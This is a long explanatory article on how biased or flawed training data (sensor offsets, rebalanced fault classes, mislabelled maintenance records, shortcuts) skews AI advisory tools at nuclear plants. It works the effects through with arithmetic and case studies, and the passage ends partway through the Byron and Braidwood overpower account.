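# Biased training data in AI advisory tools for nuclear plants: how errors arise, how they affect decisions and how they are detected

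## What are plant advisory tools, and what counts as bias in their training data?

An advisory tool at a nuclear power plant is an AI system that gives information or recommendations to a person, who decides and acts. It may flag a pump that is running too hot, or search decades of maintenance records for how an earlier crew fixed the same leak. Most of these tools use machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to records of past cases, called training data, instead of writing every rule by hand. Bias here means systematic error, which goes in the same direction across many cases and so does not average out. Biased training data can bias the tool's advice in the same direction, and the staff who read it may have little reason to notice.

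### The plant around the tool

A reactor heats water by nuclear fission, and the heat makes steam that drives a turbine and generator. Instruments throughout the plant measure temperatures, pressures, flows, water levels, vibration and the neutron population in the core. Their readings go to displays and alarms in the control room, where licensed operators run the reactor, and to the plant historian, a database of time-stamped measurements.

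Operators learn to trust their panel instruments because they are reliable and predictable, according to *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC). An operator can usually spot a faulty instrument with a channel check, which means comparing it with others that measure the same thing. Many AI systems offer no similar check, because the user sees little of how they turn inputs into outputs.

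The automatic protection system acts independently of the operators' judgement when a measured quantity passes a fixed limit, for instance by shutting the reactor down. The regulators use this system to explain the difference between automation, which follows rules that engineers wrote beforehand, and autonomy, which is the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed.

A large maintenance organisation supports the control room. Planners and technicians work from work orders, and anyone who finds a problem, from a cracked pavement to a reactor fault, writes a condition report. These records later become training data for advisory tools. Output from the training simulator can also be used this way. The simulator is a replica control room driven by a computer model of the plant, where crews rehearse accidents that a real plant may never have.

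### Three kinds of tool in use in 2026

US plants took up AI quickly in 2026. *IEEE Spectrum* reported in October that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had received an offer to bring AI into their operations that year, and that most had accepted; Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) reproduces long passages of the article. The count is loose because it includes both plants that bought a document search tool and plants that bought an equipment monitor. Power companies want more output from their existing plants and are trying to reopen closed ones, as Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) notes. Jerrold Vincent, a co-founder of the AI company Nuclearn, told *IEEE Spectrum* that the industry also has ageing hardware, an ageing workforce and a mass of regulatory paperwork. His company sells tools to address these problems, but few in the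 industry would dispute that they exist.

The tools fall roughly into three kinds.

**Equipment monitors and fault classifiers** work on sensor readings. A monitor usually contains an anomaly detector, a model that learns normal behaviour and flags departures from it. A fault classifier assigns a named fault, such as "seal failure", to a set of readings. A commercial example is Equipment AI, which Nuclearn (2026) launched in July. By the company's account, it combines sensor data with work history, operator logs, condition reports, procedures, design documents and maintenance guidance, so that an engineer can diagnose a machine or judge an alarm in one place. A plant monitors thousands of components, which produce frequent low-level alarms even on a routine day, most of them presumably harmless. Nuclearn says that the product is live at several plants and that teams there see "significant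 improvements" in alarm response and speed of diagnosis. These are a vendor's claims, made without figures for accuracy, missed faults or false alarms, and a faster diagnosis is not necessarily more accurate. Because the product uses both sensor data and written records, errors in either can affect its output.

**Inspection aids** sort through test data that people would otherwise read line by line. In ultrasonic inspection, a probe sends sound pulses into metal and records the echoes, which reveal cracks. One inspection of the openings in a reactor vessel's lid can produce more than 7 kilometres of data, and analysts have spent days or weeks searching it for the few signals that need closer review. Vattenfall, the Swedish utility, qualified and deployed a machine-learning aid for this work in 2025, Michael Ruszkowski wrote in *Nuclear News* in October 2026.

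**Document assistants** use language models, which generate text, to answer questions from technical and regulatory records. One example is NIVA, which the startup Atomic Canyon launched for the US nuclear fleet in August 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*).

These tools advise staff and do not move control rods. According to *IEEE Spectrum*, the Nuclearn and NIVA language models report to humans and stay well away from plant operations. The same article mentions plants integrating AI "into its operations", but there it evidently means running the business. An expert named Zhao, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), thinks the industry is not going to let AI "take control" of reactors.

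That describes commercial plants today, but this may change. In July 2026, Purdue University researchers used an automated system to remotely adjust a control device in their small research reactor, and they could refine the system with an AI model that simulates the reactor, according to SlashGear's *The US' First Digital Nuclear Reactor Is Carrying Out 'First-Of-A-Kind Experiments'*. Some officials want AI to do much more. At an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in December 2025, speakers including Rian Bahran of the US Department of Energy described a future in which AI designs, builds and even runs nuclear plants, according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*.

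### Where the regulators place an advisory tool

How much an error matters depends on what the tool advises on and whether anyone can catch the error in time. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC plot these two considerations on a chart. The vertical axis is the significance of a failure for safety or security. The horizontal axis is autonomy, which runs from AI that helps a person decide to AI that decides for itself with little or no supervision. The two axes divide the chart into four regions.

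| Region | Effect of an AI failure | Who decides | What the regulators say of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Minimal or none | A person, with AI help | There may be more flexibility in deployment |
| Two | Minimal or none | The AI, with some or no supervision | People may have less time to intervene; the model needs upkeep and change control |
| Three | Could be significant | A person, with AI help | People can verify the output before acting, and need a robust process for doing so |
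| Four | Could be significant | The AI, with some or no supervision | People may be unable to verify in time, so the AI must work or sturdier systems must contain its failure |

By definition, an advisory tool belongs in region one or region three. The regulators give systems that aid the design or maintenance of safety systems as examples for region three, and AI-optimised control and protection algorithms as examples for region four. The same product can change region without a change to its software. An equipment monitor that watches a pump in the turbine hall would probably be in region one. The same monitor on an emergency cooling pump would be in region three, where an undetected error could significantly affect safety. The regulators add that AI systems installed at several reactor sites could suffer common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent items fail for one shared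 reason. A flaw in shared training data is an obvious possible reason.

An example from the regulators shows that the line between the chart's lower and upper regions is less firm than it looks. An AI system analyses maintenance data from the turbine side of a plant to find tasks that staff could do less often. Bad recommendations can affect reactor safety even though the turbine is not a safety system. Less maintenance makes spurious turbine trips (unneeded automatic stops) more likely. These lead to reactor trips, each of which places a demand on the reactor's safety systems that good practice tries to avoid. If technicians had fixed many small turbine faults without recording them, the data would make the machines look healthier than they were, and the system would tend to recommend too little maintenance across the whole turbine hall.

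The chart does not measure risk, and the regulators do not claim that it does. They also state that their paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance.

### How a model learns from examples

Take the simplest possible equipment monitor, a model that estimates how hot a pump bearing should be from the load on its motor. Load is the input, a measured quantity that the model receives. The answer attached to each training example is the label, here the bearing temperature that the plant recorded at that load. Suppose there are three examples: 60 °C at 50% load, 65 °C at 75% and 70 °C at full load. The model has the form

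expected temperature = 50 + *w* × load,

where *w* is a number that training must find.

Training starts with a guess, here *w* = 0.1, which gives 55, 57.5 and 60 °C. These are too low by 5, 7.5 and 10 degrees. A loss function turns these misses into a single score, often by squaring each one and taking the mean, which here gives about 60.4. A training program then changes *w* in whichever direction lowers the loss. At *w* = 0.15 the loss is 15.1, and at *w* = 0.2 it is zero, so training stops. Real models have thousands or billions of adjustable numbers and never reach zero on real data, but the procedure is broadly the same. "Learning" means only this adjustment. The program uses the recorded numbers and cannot check them against the pump, so it fits the model to wrong records in the same way as correct ones.

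Once in service, the monitor compares each measurement with the expected value. The difference between them is the residual. At 90% load the expected value is 68 °C, so a sensor reading of 76 °C gives a residual of 8 degrees. The monitor raises a flag if the residual exceeds a threshold that engineers have chosen.

A fault classifier learns the same way, but with a different loss. It gives each possible fault a probability, and the usual loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the labelled fault. If the label is "seal failure" and the model gave that fault 0.9, the loss is 0.11; if it gave 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Training therefore pushes the model towards whichever fault is labelled, and the label is usually what a technician wrote down.

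A low loss on the training examples proves little, since a large enough model can reproduce them without capturing any pattern that holds for other data. Developers therefore hold some examples back as a test set and score the finished model on those. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC likewise describe training a system on one body of data and using independent data to show whether its performance meets expectations. If developers split one archive at random, the test examples are new to the model but not fully independent, because they come from the same sensors and technicians. The score then measures agreement with the archive, which may differ from the ground truth, the best independent evidence of what was true.

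### Systematic error, random error and unfairness

Suppose a bearing is at exactly 70.0 °C, as a freshly calibrated reference thermometer confirms. Two plant sensors each take four readings.

| | Readings (°C) | Mean | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A | 69.2, 70.9, 70.3, 69.6 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Sensor B | 67.2, 68.9, 68.3, 67.6 | 68.0 | −2.0 |

Sensor A has only random error, scatter that differs from reading to reading. Sensor B has the same scatter plus a systematic error of two degrees. The mean squared error splits exactly into the two parts:

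mean squared error = bias² + variance.

For A it is 0 + 0.425, and for B it is 4 + 0.425. More data reduces only the second term. If an engineer averages a hundred independent readings, the typical scatter falls from about 0.65 degrees to about 0.07, but B's average stays two degrees low. B's readings scatter no more than A's, so only a comparison with the reference thermometer reveals the offset.

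In most public discussion of AI, "bias" means unfair treatment of groups of people, as when a hiring model underrates women. The regulators treat that subject separately, listing non-discrimination under AI ethics with privacy and individual rights. That sense overlaps with the one used here, because a model that underrates one group of applicants also makes errors that lean in one direction. In a plant, though, the poorly represented group is more likely to be a pump design or the hours when the reactor runs at low power.

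CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that incomplete, biased or inaccurate data could lead to erroneous outputs "with potentially unacceptable consequences". They list the three as separate deficiencies, but gaps and inaccuracies can themselves produce bias if they run in one direction. For example, an archive of 1,000 pump faults, 250 of them seal failures, might lose 200 records. If the losses fall evenly across fault types, 200 of the remaining 800 records are seal failures, still 25%. The archive is incomplete but not biased, and a classifier has less to learn from. If all 200 lost records were seal failures, only 50 of the remaining 800 are seal failures, or about 6%. The archive is then biased as well as incomplete, and the classifier will learn that a common fault is rare.

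The regulators present this warning as a matter of principle and cite no plant incident. They also acknowledge that experience with AI in nuclear safety applications is limited, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence either way.

Bias also depends on what the tool is for. The regulators warn separately that a system may perform poorly when its inputs in service differ greatly from those in training or testing, which is known as distribution shift. Their examples include a camera system trained to detect fire in an auxiliary building but then used in a room of safety equipment, and a weld-inspection model trained on one type of metal weld but then used on another. In both cases, the training data may have been sound for the original job. Katya Le Blanc, also quoted by the American Nuclear Society, advises plants to define the problem and its requirements first, and then to apply AI "in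 a way that is consistent with the data that you have".

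## How does flawed data turn into a systematic error?

Training fits a model to its records, right or wrong, so records with a consistent error produce a model with the same error. The flaw may be in the recorded values, the mix of cases, the labels, or an irrelevant detail that happens to occur alongside plant faults. The size of the resulting error can be calculated with fairly simple arithmetic.

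### Offsets in the recorded values

Suppose a plant has recorded a bearing's temperature many times at the same load, and a model must give one expected value, *c*, for that load. Training with squared error finds the *c* that minimizes the sum of (reading − *c*)². That *c* is the mean of the readings, because the slope of the sum, −2 × the sum of (reading − *c*), is zero there. If each reading is the true temperature plus a fixed offset *b* and some scatter, the model therefore learns roughly the true temperature plus *b*.

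The pump monitor in the earlier example learned 50 + 0.2 × load from readings of 60, 65 and 70 °C. If its sensor had read two degrees low, the records would show 58, 63 and 68 °C, and a program that can adjust both numbers would learn 48 + 0.2 × load. That formula fits the records perfectly but is two degrees too low at every load. The residual stays correct as long as the same sensor is in place, because the reading and the expected value are low by the same amount. Once a technician recalibrates the sensor, every residual is two degrees too high. If the sensor had originally read two degrees high, the bearing could run up to two degrees hotter than normal after recalibration without producing a positive residual.

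The split of squared error into bias² and variance also applies to the mean of *n* independent readings. Averaging divides the variance by *n* and leaves the offset untouched, so

expected squared error = *b*² + σ²/*n*,

where σ is the standard deviation, the typical size of the scatter in one reading. With invented values of *b* = 2 °C and σ = 3 °C, the formula gives:

| Readings averaged (*n*) | *b*² | σ²/*n* | Expected squared error | Typical error (°C) |
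|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.09 | 4.09 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.0009 | 4.0009 | 2.0 |

The average of three readings from a sensor with the same scatter but no offset would have an expected squared error of 3, which is lower than that of the average of ten thousand readings from this sensor. An engineer who calculated the margin of error from the scatter alone would get about 0.06 °C for the ten thousand readings, even though their average is two degrees off.

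The same thing happened on a large scale in public health. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with the official US count. One recruited people through Facebook and drew about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. Another, a panel of about 1,000 people recruited by post from a list of addresses, was off by 4.2 points. In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of 10 people.

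The offset in that survey came from who answered, not from a faulty instrument. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the survey underrepresented them by nearly 20 percentage points, which explains part of the error. Bradley and colleagues warn that collecting more data of this kind makes people more confident in a wrong result.

### The wrong share of faults

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report in *Analysis and Applications of Deep Learning with Finite Samples* that normal records from nuclear plants far outnumber abnormal ones, and that models trained on them tend to favour the common class and do badly on the rare one. Developers often rebalance the data by copying fault examples, dropping normal ones or generating synthetic faults until the classes are closer to equal. If they make the classes exactly equal, half of the cases the classifier learns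 from are faults, although faults are rare in the plant itself.

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the resulting error. It is easiest to state in odds, which are a probability divided by its complement, so that 0.95 becomes 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19 to 1. The odds of a fault given some readings equal the prior odds, which apply before anyone looks at the readings, multiplied by how much more common those readings are in faulty equipment than in normal equipment. Copying or dropping examples at random changes only the prior odds. It follows that

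true odds = model odds × (plant prior odds ÷ training prior odds).

A hypothetical classifier is trained on data in which half the cases are faults, so the prior odds of a fault are 1. It gives a pump a score of 0.95, which corresponds to odds of 19. At the plant, 1 case in 1,000 is a fault, so the prior odds are 1/999. The true odds for the pump are therefore 19/999, a probability of about 1.9%.

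Suppose a pattern of readings occurs in 19% of faults and 1% of normal cases. In a balanced set of 1,000 cases, it occurs in 95 faults and 5 normal cases, so a score of 0.95 is correct. Among 100,000 cases at the plant, only 100 are faults. The pattern occurs in 19 of those faults and in 999 of the 99,900 normal cases, so only 19 of the 1,018 alarms are real.

The error can also make a fault look less likely than it is. Suppose a classifier learned from pump records with a 0.1% fault rate, and a bad batch of seals then raises the rate to 10%. The prior odds of a fault rise 111-fold, from 1/999 to 1/9. If the classifier gives a pump a score of 0.05, an engineer would read that as a 5% chance of a fault, or odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 111 gives about 5.8 to 1, so the true probability is about 85%.

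In both cases the error is systematic. Every score from the balanced classifier is too high by the same amount in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), ln 999 or about 6.9. The order of the scores does not change, so a tool that only ranks pumps for inspection is unaffected. But a tool that displays a probability, or raises an alarm when the probability is above a fixed threshold, can be badly wrong.

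*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular method for generating synthetic examples of a rare class, summarises the evidence on rebalancing, most of which comes from medicine. In 2022, van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that rebalancing made logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, strongly overestimate the probability of the rare class. Rebalancing did not improve the ranking of cases, and moving the cut-off balanced missed cases against false alarms at least as well. In 2025, Carriero and colleagues extended the result to machine-learning models. In all their simulations, models without rebalancing had equal or better calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), on clinical risk models, adds that standard recalibration could not fully repair the damage.

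The odds formula can repair some of it, under conditions that a plant may not meet:

- The readings typical of each class must stay the same while the frequencies change, a situation that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) calls prior shift. If the bad batch of seals fails in a new way, the formula no longer holds. Synthetic faults break the same condition. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that the correction works after developers drop normal cases but not after they add SMOTE's synthetic ones, which distort what a typical fault looks like.
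- The scores must be well calibrated for the training mix. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, point out that those of modern neural networks are not. The formula carries such errors over. An error in log-odds keeps its size under the new frequencies, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives, although it may look larger or smaller as a probability.
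- Someone must know how often the fault really occurs at the plant, which is hard to establish for a fault that has happened twice in thirty years.

### Faults that the log calls normal

Suppose a certain pattern of readings means a fault with true probability *p*. Technicians log a share *m* of real faults as normal, and a share *f* of normal cases as faults. Over many such cases, training pushes the model's output towards the proportion labelled as faults:

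learned probability = (1 − *m*) × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*).

Suppose technicians log 40% of real faults as normal but never log normal equipment as faulty (all figures in this example are invented). When the true probability of a fault is 0.70, the tool learns a probability of 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42. If it raises a flag at 0.5, it does not flag this equipment, even though the equipment is more likely faulty than not. The learned probability reaches 0.5 only when the true one reaches 0.83, so the tool misses all equipment with a true fault probability between 0.5 and 0.83.

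If technicians instead mislabel 20% of cases in both directions, the true 0.70 becomes 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62, which is still above 0.5, so the decision does not change. This holds for any value of *p*, because these symmetric errors move every probability towards 0.5 but never across it. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) treats symmetric and one-sided errors as examples of the same general problem, in which the inputs are distributed as usual but the probability of each label at a given input has changed.

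However, symmetric errors are harmless only at a cut-off of 0.5. A plant that wants early warning might set the cut-off at 0.1. If 20% of labels are wrong in each direction, the tool learns a probability of 0.2 even for a pump that is certainly healthy, so it flags every pump.

As long as *m* and *f* add up to less than 1, the learned probability still rises with the true one. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) sets a similar condition, measuring noise as the share of each labelled class that belongs to the other. An engineer who knew the error rates could then correct for them by lowering the cut-off, from 0.5 to 0.3 in the one-sided example.

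That remedy assumes that technicians overlook all faults equally often, which seems unlikely. They would be more likely to fix a slight leak without recording it than a seized pump. Suppose they leave out half of the faults behind one pattern of readings, so that the tool estimates a probability of 0.40 when the true one is 0.80. If they leave out only a tenth of the faults behind another pattern, a true probability of 0.60 becomes 0.54. The tool then wrongly ranks pumps with the second pattern as more likely to be faulty than pumps with the first, and no single cut-off can correct this.

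### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that accompanies the fault in the training data but is not reliably linked to it in service. Suppose technicians attach a temporary high-speed vibration logger to pumps they already suspect. In the archive, such loggers produced 90% of fault records but only 10% of normal records (these figures are also invented). The recording speed does not measure the seal's condition, but it predicts the label well, so the model learns to give it weight.

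If the model treats the logger as separate evidence, it multiplies the odds of a fault by 90 ÷ 10 = 9 when a logger is present, and divides them by 9 when it is absent. The plant then puts the tool into service on pumps with ordinary sensors:

model odds = true odds ÷ 9.

A pump with a true fault probability of 0.70 gets a score of 0.21. If the plant instead fitted fast loggers to every pump, the same pump would score 0.95. Scores across the whole plant are too low in the first case and too high in the second.

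*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a radiology experiment on shortcuts. The researchers trained a neural network on pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images counted as pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

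The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by institution scored 0.861 on the pooled test. The network scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH, so much of its apparent skill came from telling the two apart. Another network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two institutions. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient revealed the source, but so did most other regions of the image.

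To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the institutions changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same institutions | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
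| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the best test score did worst in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection held only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730. Still, the pattern holds whichever institution has the higher rate, and it is hard to explain unless the networks used a shortcut.

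Using data from a single site does not always prevent this problem. Mount Sinai's emergency department and inpatient wards used scanners from different makers, and a neural network distinguished emergency from inpatient images without error. The emergency images were also stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the X-rays manually. The same problem could arise at a nuclear plant where two units use sensors from different suppliers.

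Some shortcuts arise because the training data records the response to a fault along with the fault itself. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on X-rays, so a network trained to detect collapsed lungs can learn to detect drains instead. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The patients without drains include those not yet diagnosed, for whom the tool would be most useful. In a nuclear plant, a model could similarly learn to detect an open work order or a reduced pump speed instead of the fault that led to it.

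The researchers' own experiment used MedCLIP, a more recent model pre-trained on several large collections of medical images and reports. The gap was much smaller, 0.840 against 0.812. This is encouraging, but the model was overconfident on images with and without drains, and the drain labels were unreliable. Of five images they examined, three showed a drain but were labelled as having none.

### Why the test score stays high

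A held-out test can reveal a flaw in the training data only if the test data don't share it. The pump monitor that learned from a sensor reading two degrees low would match new readings from that sensor, because they are also two degrees low. Similarly, in a test set with as many faults as normal cases, 95% of the cases that score 0.95 are faults, so the score looks well calibrated. At a plant where faults are rare, a smaller share of the cases with that score would be faults.

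When labels are wrong, a better tool can get a worse score. Among 100 pumps with a true fault probability of 0.70, 70 would be faulty. If technicians again log 40% of the faults as normal, the log shows 42 faulty pumps and 58 normal ones. A tool that calls every pump normal then matches 58 labels but is correct for only 30 pumps, while a tool that calls every pump faulty matches only 42 labels but is correct for 70 pumps.

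The effect on real machinery can be very large. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, trained neural networks to identify bearing faults from vibration. They then changed only the recordings used to test each trained network. The table gives the average AUC on raw vibration signals from two public collections, recorded at Case Western Reserve University and Paderborn University.

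| Test recordings | Case Western | Paderborn |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Bearings used in training, under other operating conditions | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Bearings used in training, same conditions, repeat recording | not tested | 0.99 |

The networks had largely memorised individual bearings along with their labels. On Paderborn bearings that were not in the training data, they did little better than a coin toss on average, although results varied widely between runs. When a plant replaces a worn bearing, the new one is also missing from its monitor's training data.

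Weaker training cannot explain the gap, because the same network produced all the scores in each comparison. Earlier studies did not rule this out, because their training and test sets changed together.

Researchers commonly make this mistake. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults. Eight split their data at random, nine split them by operating condition or a similar variable, and one did not explain its method. All but one claimed results above 97%. Part of the sample was hand-picked, so it does not show how common the mistake is across the field. Still, a plant engineer should not take a figure of 99% from this literature at face value.

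### When more data or a better model helps

More data help most when they differ from what the developers already have. Thousands of extra hours from one pump would mostly shrink the σ²/*n* term. Vieira and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of bearings from a University of Ottawa dataset, adjusting training length so that each network processed about the same number of samples. The networks trained on more bearings did better on new ones.

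More data also helps when label errors are symmetric. If such errors lower a learned probability from 0.70 to 0.62, it is closer to the 0.5 cut-off, so a developer needs roughly three times as many examples to be equally sure which side it falls on. With enough examples, the decision is correct. If technicians instead leave out 40% of faults, the probability falls to 0.42, and extra examples only bring the model's estimate closer to that figure, which is below the cut-off.

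A more flexible model removes errors caused by an overly simple one, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, but it can also fit wrong records more closely. Vieira and colleagues show the risk with simulated bearings, each of which has a few weak signs of a fault and one strong sign of its identity. The best possible accuracy from the fault signs alone is 90.3%. Logistic regression, which could use every identity sign at once, exceeded that limit on bearings from its training set. On new bearings, a small decision tree that could use only a few signs did better than logistic regression once the training set held four or more bearings. Developers who relied on the test with familiar bearings would then have chosen the worse model.

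Engineering knowledge sometimes helps more than a larger network. On the Paderborn data, the researchers replaced the raw signal with its envelope spectrum, a standard analysis that brings out the regular impacts of a damaged bearing, and the score on unfamiliar bearings rose from 0.54 to 0.77. The same change made almost no difference in the matching Case Western experiment. But in a separate evaluation on the Case Western data, a simpler model with hand-chosen inputs scored 0.85, while the neural network scored between 0.63 and 0.75.

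Training on data in which the cue does not predict the fault can correct a shortcut, as with the X-ray set with equal pneumonia rates. When the model sees such data also matters. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports experiments with image classifiers in which surface texture predicted the label early in training. The classifiers scored well on matching test images but often failed when the texture pointed to the wrong label. Blurring or otherwise degrading the images did not reliably help while texture still predicted the label. Making texture less predictive early on did help, but later training on images with a strong texture shortcut could quickly undo the gain. A vendor that trains a monitor on a varied fleet and then fine-tunes it on one plant's archive might lose the benefit of that variety in the same way, although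 these experiments used simple images, not plant data.

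## Which errors enter through a plant's instruments and maintenance records?

A training example from a nuclear plant usually joins a set of readings from the data historian with a label that someone worked out from a work order. Instruments can misread for years without anyone being sure of it, as happened at two Illinois plants that ran their reactors above licensed power. Staff write maintenance records to get repairs done and accounted for, not to establish when a fault began.

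### Errors at the sensor

A sensor turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal, which the plant's electronics convert into degrees or bar. Calibration sets that conversion, so a calibration mistake shifts every later reading, as happened with the pump sensor that read two degrees low.

Drift is harder to handle because the offset grows. Suppose a sensor's reading rises by 0.1 °C a month while the bearing's temperature stays constant. A monitor trained on the first two years learns an expected value about 1.2 °C too high, which is the average offset over that period. A year later the offset is 3.6 °C, so a healthy bearing shows a residual of 2.4 °C.

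Developers could retrain the monitor every month on the latest twelve months of data. The expected value then trails the reading by about six months of drift, so the residual stays near 0.6 °C, well below any likely alarm threshold. The same thing happens if the sensor is accurate and the bearing is warming by 0.1 °C a month, so developers cannot use that sensor's record alone to tell drift from real warming.

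Replacing a sensor causes a sudden step in the recorded readings. The plant's data historian may keep recording under the same name when technicians fit a new device, so one column of data can contain readings from two instruments. If the old sensor read two degrees low for half of the training period and the new one reads correctly, the monitor learns a value about one degree low, which is wrong for both sensors.

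### Errors in the archive

Data historians often save space by storing a reading only when it differs from the last stored one by more than a set amount, called a deadband. With a deadband of 0.5 °C, the archived temperature is on average about 0.25 °C too low during a steady rise and about 0.25 °C too high during a steady fall. These errors cancel over a long period but not within a single warming trend, which is the pattern an equipment monitor most needs to learn.

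Some data exports fill the gaps between stored values with a straight line. Suppose the archive holds 70 °C at 8:00 and 74 °C at 10:00, and the temperature actually jumped just before 10:00. The export shows 72 °C at 9:00, almost an hour before the jump. A model trained on this export learns to rely on an early rise that will be missing from live sensor readings. If the test data come from the same export, they contain the same false rise, and the model's test score will be too high.

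A model matches readings by their timestamps, so a clock error can make it compare readings taken at different moments. The pump monitor calculates the expected temperature as 50 + 0.2 × load. If the load readings carry timestamps five minutes late while load rises by one percentage point a minute, each temperature is paired with a load five points too low. The expected temperature is then one degree too low and the residual one degree too high. When load falls, the expected temperature is too high and the residual too low.

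Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, found several of these problems in data from Salem, a New Jersey plant run by PSEG Nuclear. They wanted to detect debris in the circulating water system, which pumps river water through the condenser to cool the steam leaving the turbine. *Technical Basis for Advanced Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Adoption in Nuclear* (Agarwal, Walker and colleagues, 2022) explains that Salem's data historian stored readings every minute, but the team received only hourly values because of limits on file size. The data had outliers, gaps, duplicate timestamps, daylight-saving entries and text where numbers belonged.

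The team removed outliers with statistical filters and filled continuous gaps with a moving average over 500 to 700 hours, or three to four weeks. This average is reasonable for a steady signal, but it can understate a slowly developing fault. If a temperature difference rose steadily by 2 °F over 33 days and then the data stopped, an average over the previous 600 hours would fill the gap with a value about 0.8 °F too low, losing more than a third of the rise. Outlier filters can also remove a brief real disturbance because it looks like a bad reading.

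### How a flow meter sets reactor power

Some values in the archive are calculations rather than measurements, and an error in one input passes into the result. Reactor thermal power is an important example. Operators of a pressurised water reactor can calculate it from the feedwater, the water that the plant pumps into its steam generators:

thermal power ≈ feedwater flow × heat added to each kilogram.

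With round figures, 2,000 kg/s × 1.8 MJ/kg gives 3,600 MW. A flow reading 1% too high makes the calculated power 1% too high, or 36 MW.

Plants have typically measured this flow with a venturi, a narrowed section of pipe. Water speeds up in the narrow part and its pressure drops, and the flow is proportional to the square root of that drop. Deposits, known as fouling, can increase the pressure drop at the same flow. If the drop rises by 2%, the indicated flow and the calculated power rise by about 1%. Operators hold the calculated power at the licensed limit, so the reactor runs at about 99% of that limit. The error is on the safe side, but the plant generates less electricity to sell.

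To recover this output, some plants fitted ultrasonic meters to their feedwater pipes. The type at issue here sends sound across the pipe at two points. Eddies in the water leave a pattern in the signal, and the time this pattern takes to travel between the points gives the speed of the water. Exelon's *Byron Station Thermal Power Measurement* (2003), a set of slides for the US regulator, gives the next step:

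correction factor = ultrasonic flow ÷ venturi flow.

The plant multiplies the venturi reading by this factor. If a fouled venturi reads 101 when the true flow is 100, and the ultrasonic meter correctly reads 100, the factor is 0.99 and the correction works. But if the venturi is accurate and the ultrasonic meter reads 2.5% low, the factor is 0.975, and a reactor at full power appears to be at 97.5%. Operators then raise power until the calculation shows 100%, which brings true power to 100 ÷ 0.975, or about 102.6%.

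### Overpower at Byron and Braidwood

Something similar happened at Byron and Braidwood, two Exelon plants in Illinois with two reactors each. Braidwood began using the ultrasonic correction in June 1999 and Byron in May 2000. Byron then produced more electricity than Braidwood, although their reactors were supposed to be identical.

Exelon spent years looking for the reason. In February 2002 an internal review found anomalies in how quickly Byron was using up its fuel, and the plant stopped applying the correction. It resumed the correction after Exelon's fuel specialists judged that fuel use was within the predicted range. A month later, staff and the meter's vendor concluded that the meters were measuring flow as designed.

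In August 2003, engineers at Byron 1 compared the total flow from the four meters on the individual feedwater lines with the flow from another ultrasonic meter on the common pipe upstream. The two totals differed by 1.572%, more than the allowed 0.70%, so Byron reduced power and stopped using the correction. Braidwood 1 had passed the same comparison in May, so Exelon considered it unaffected.

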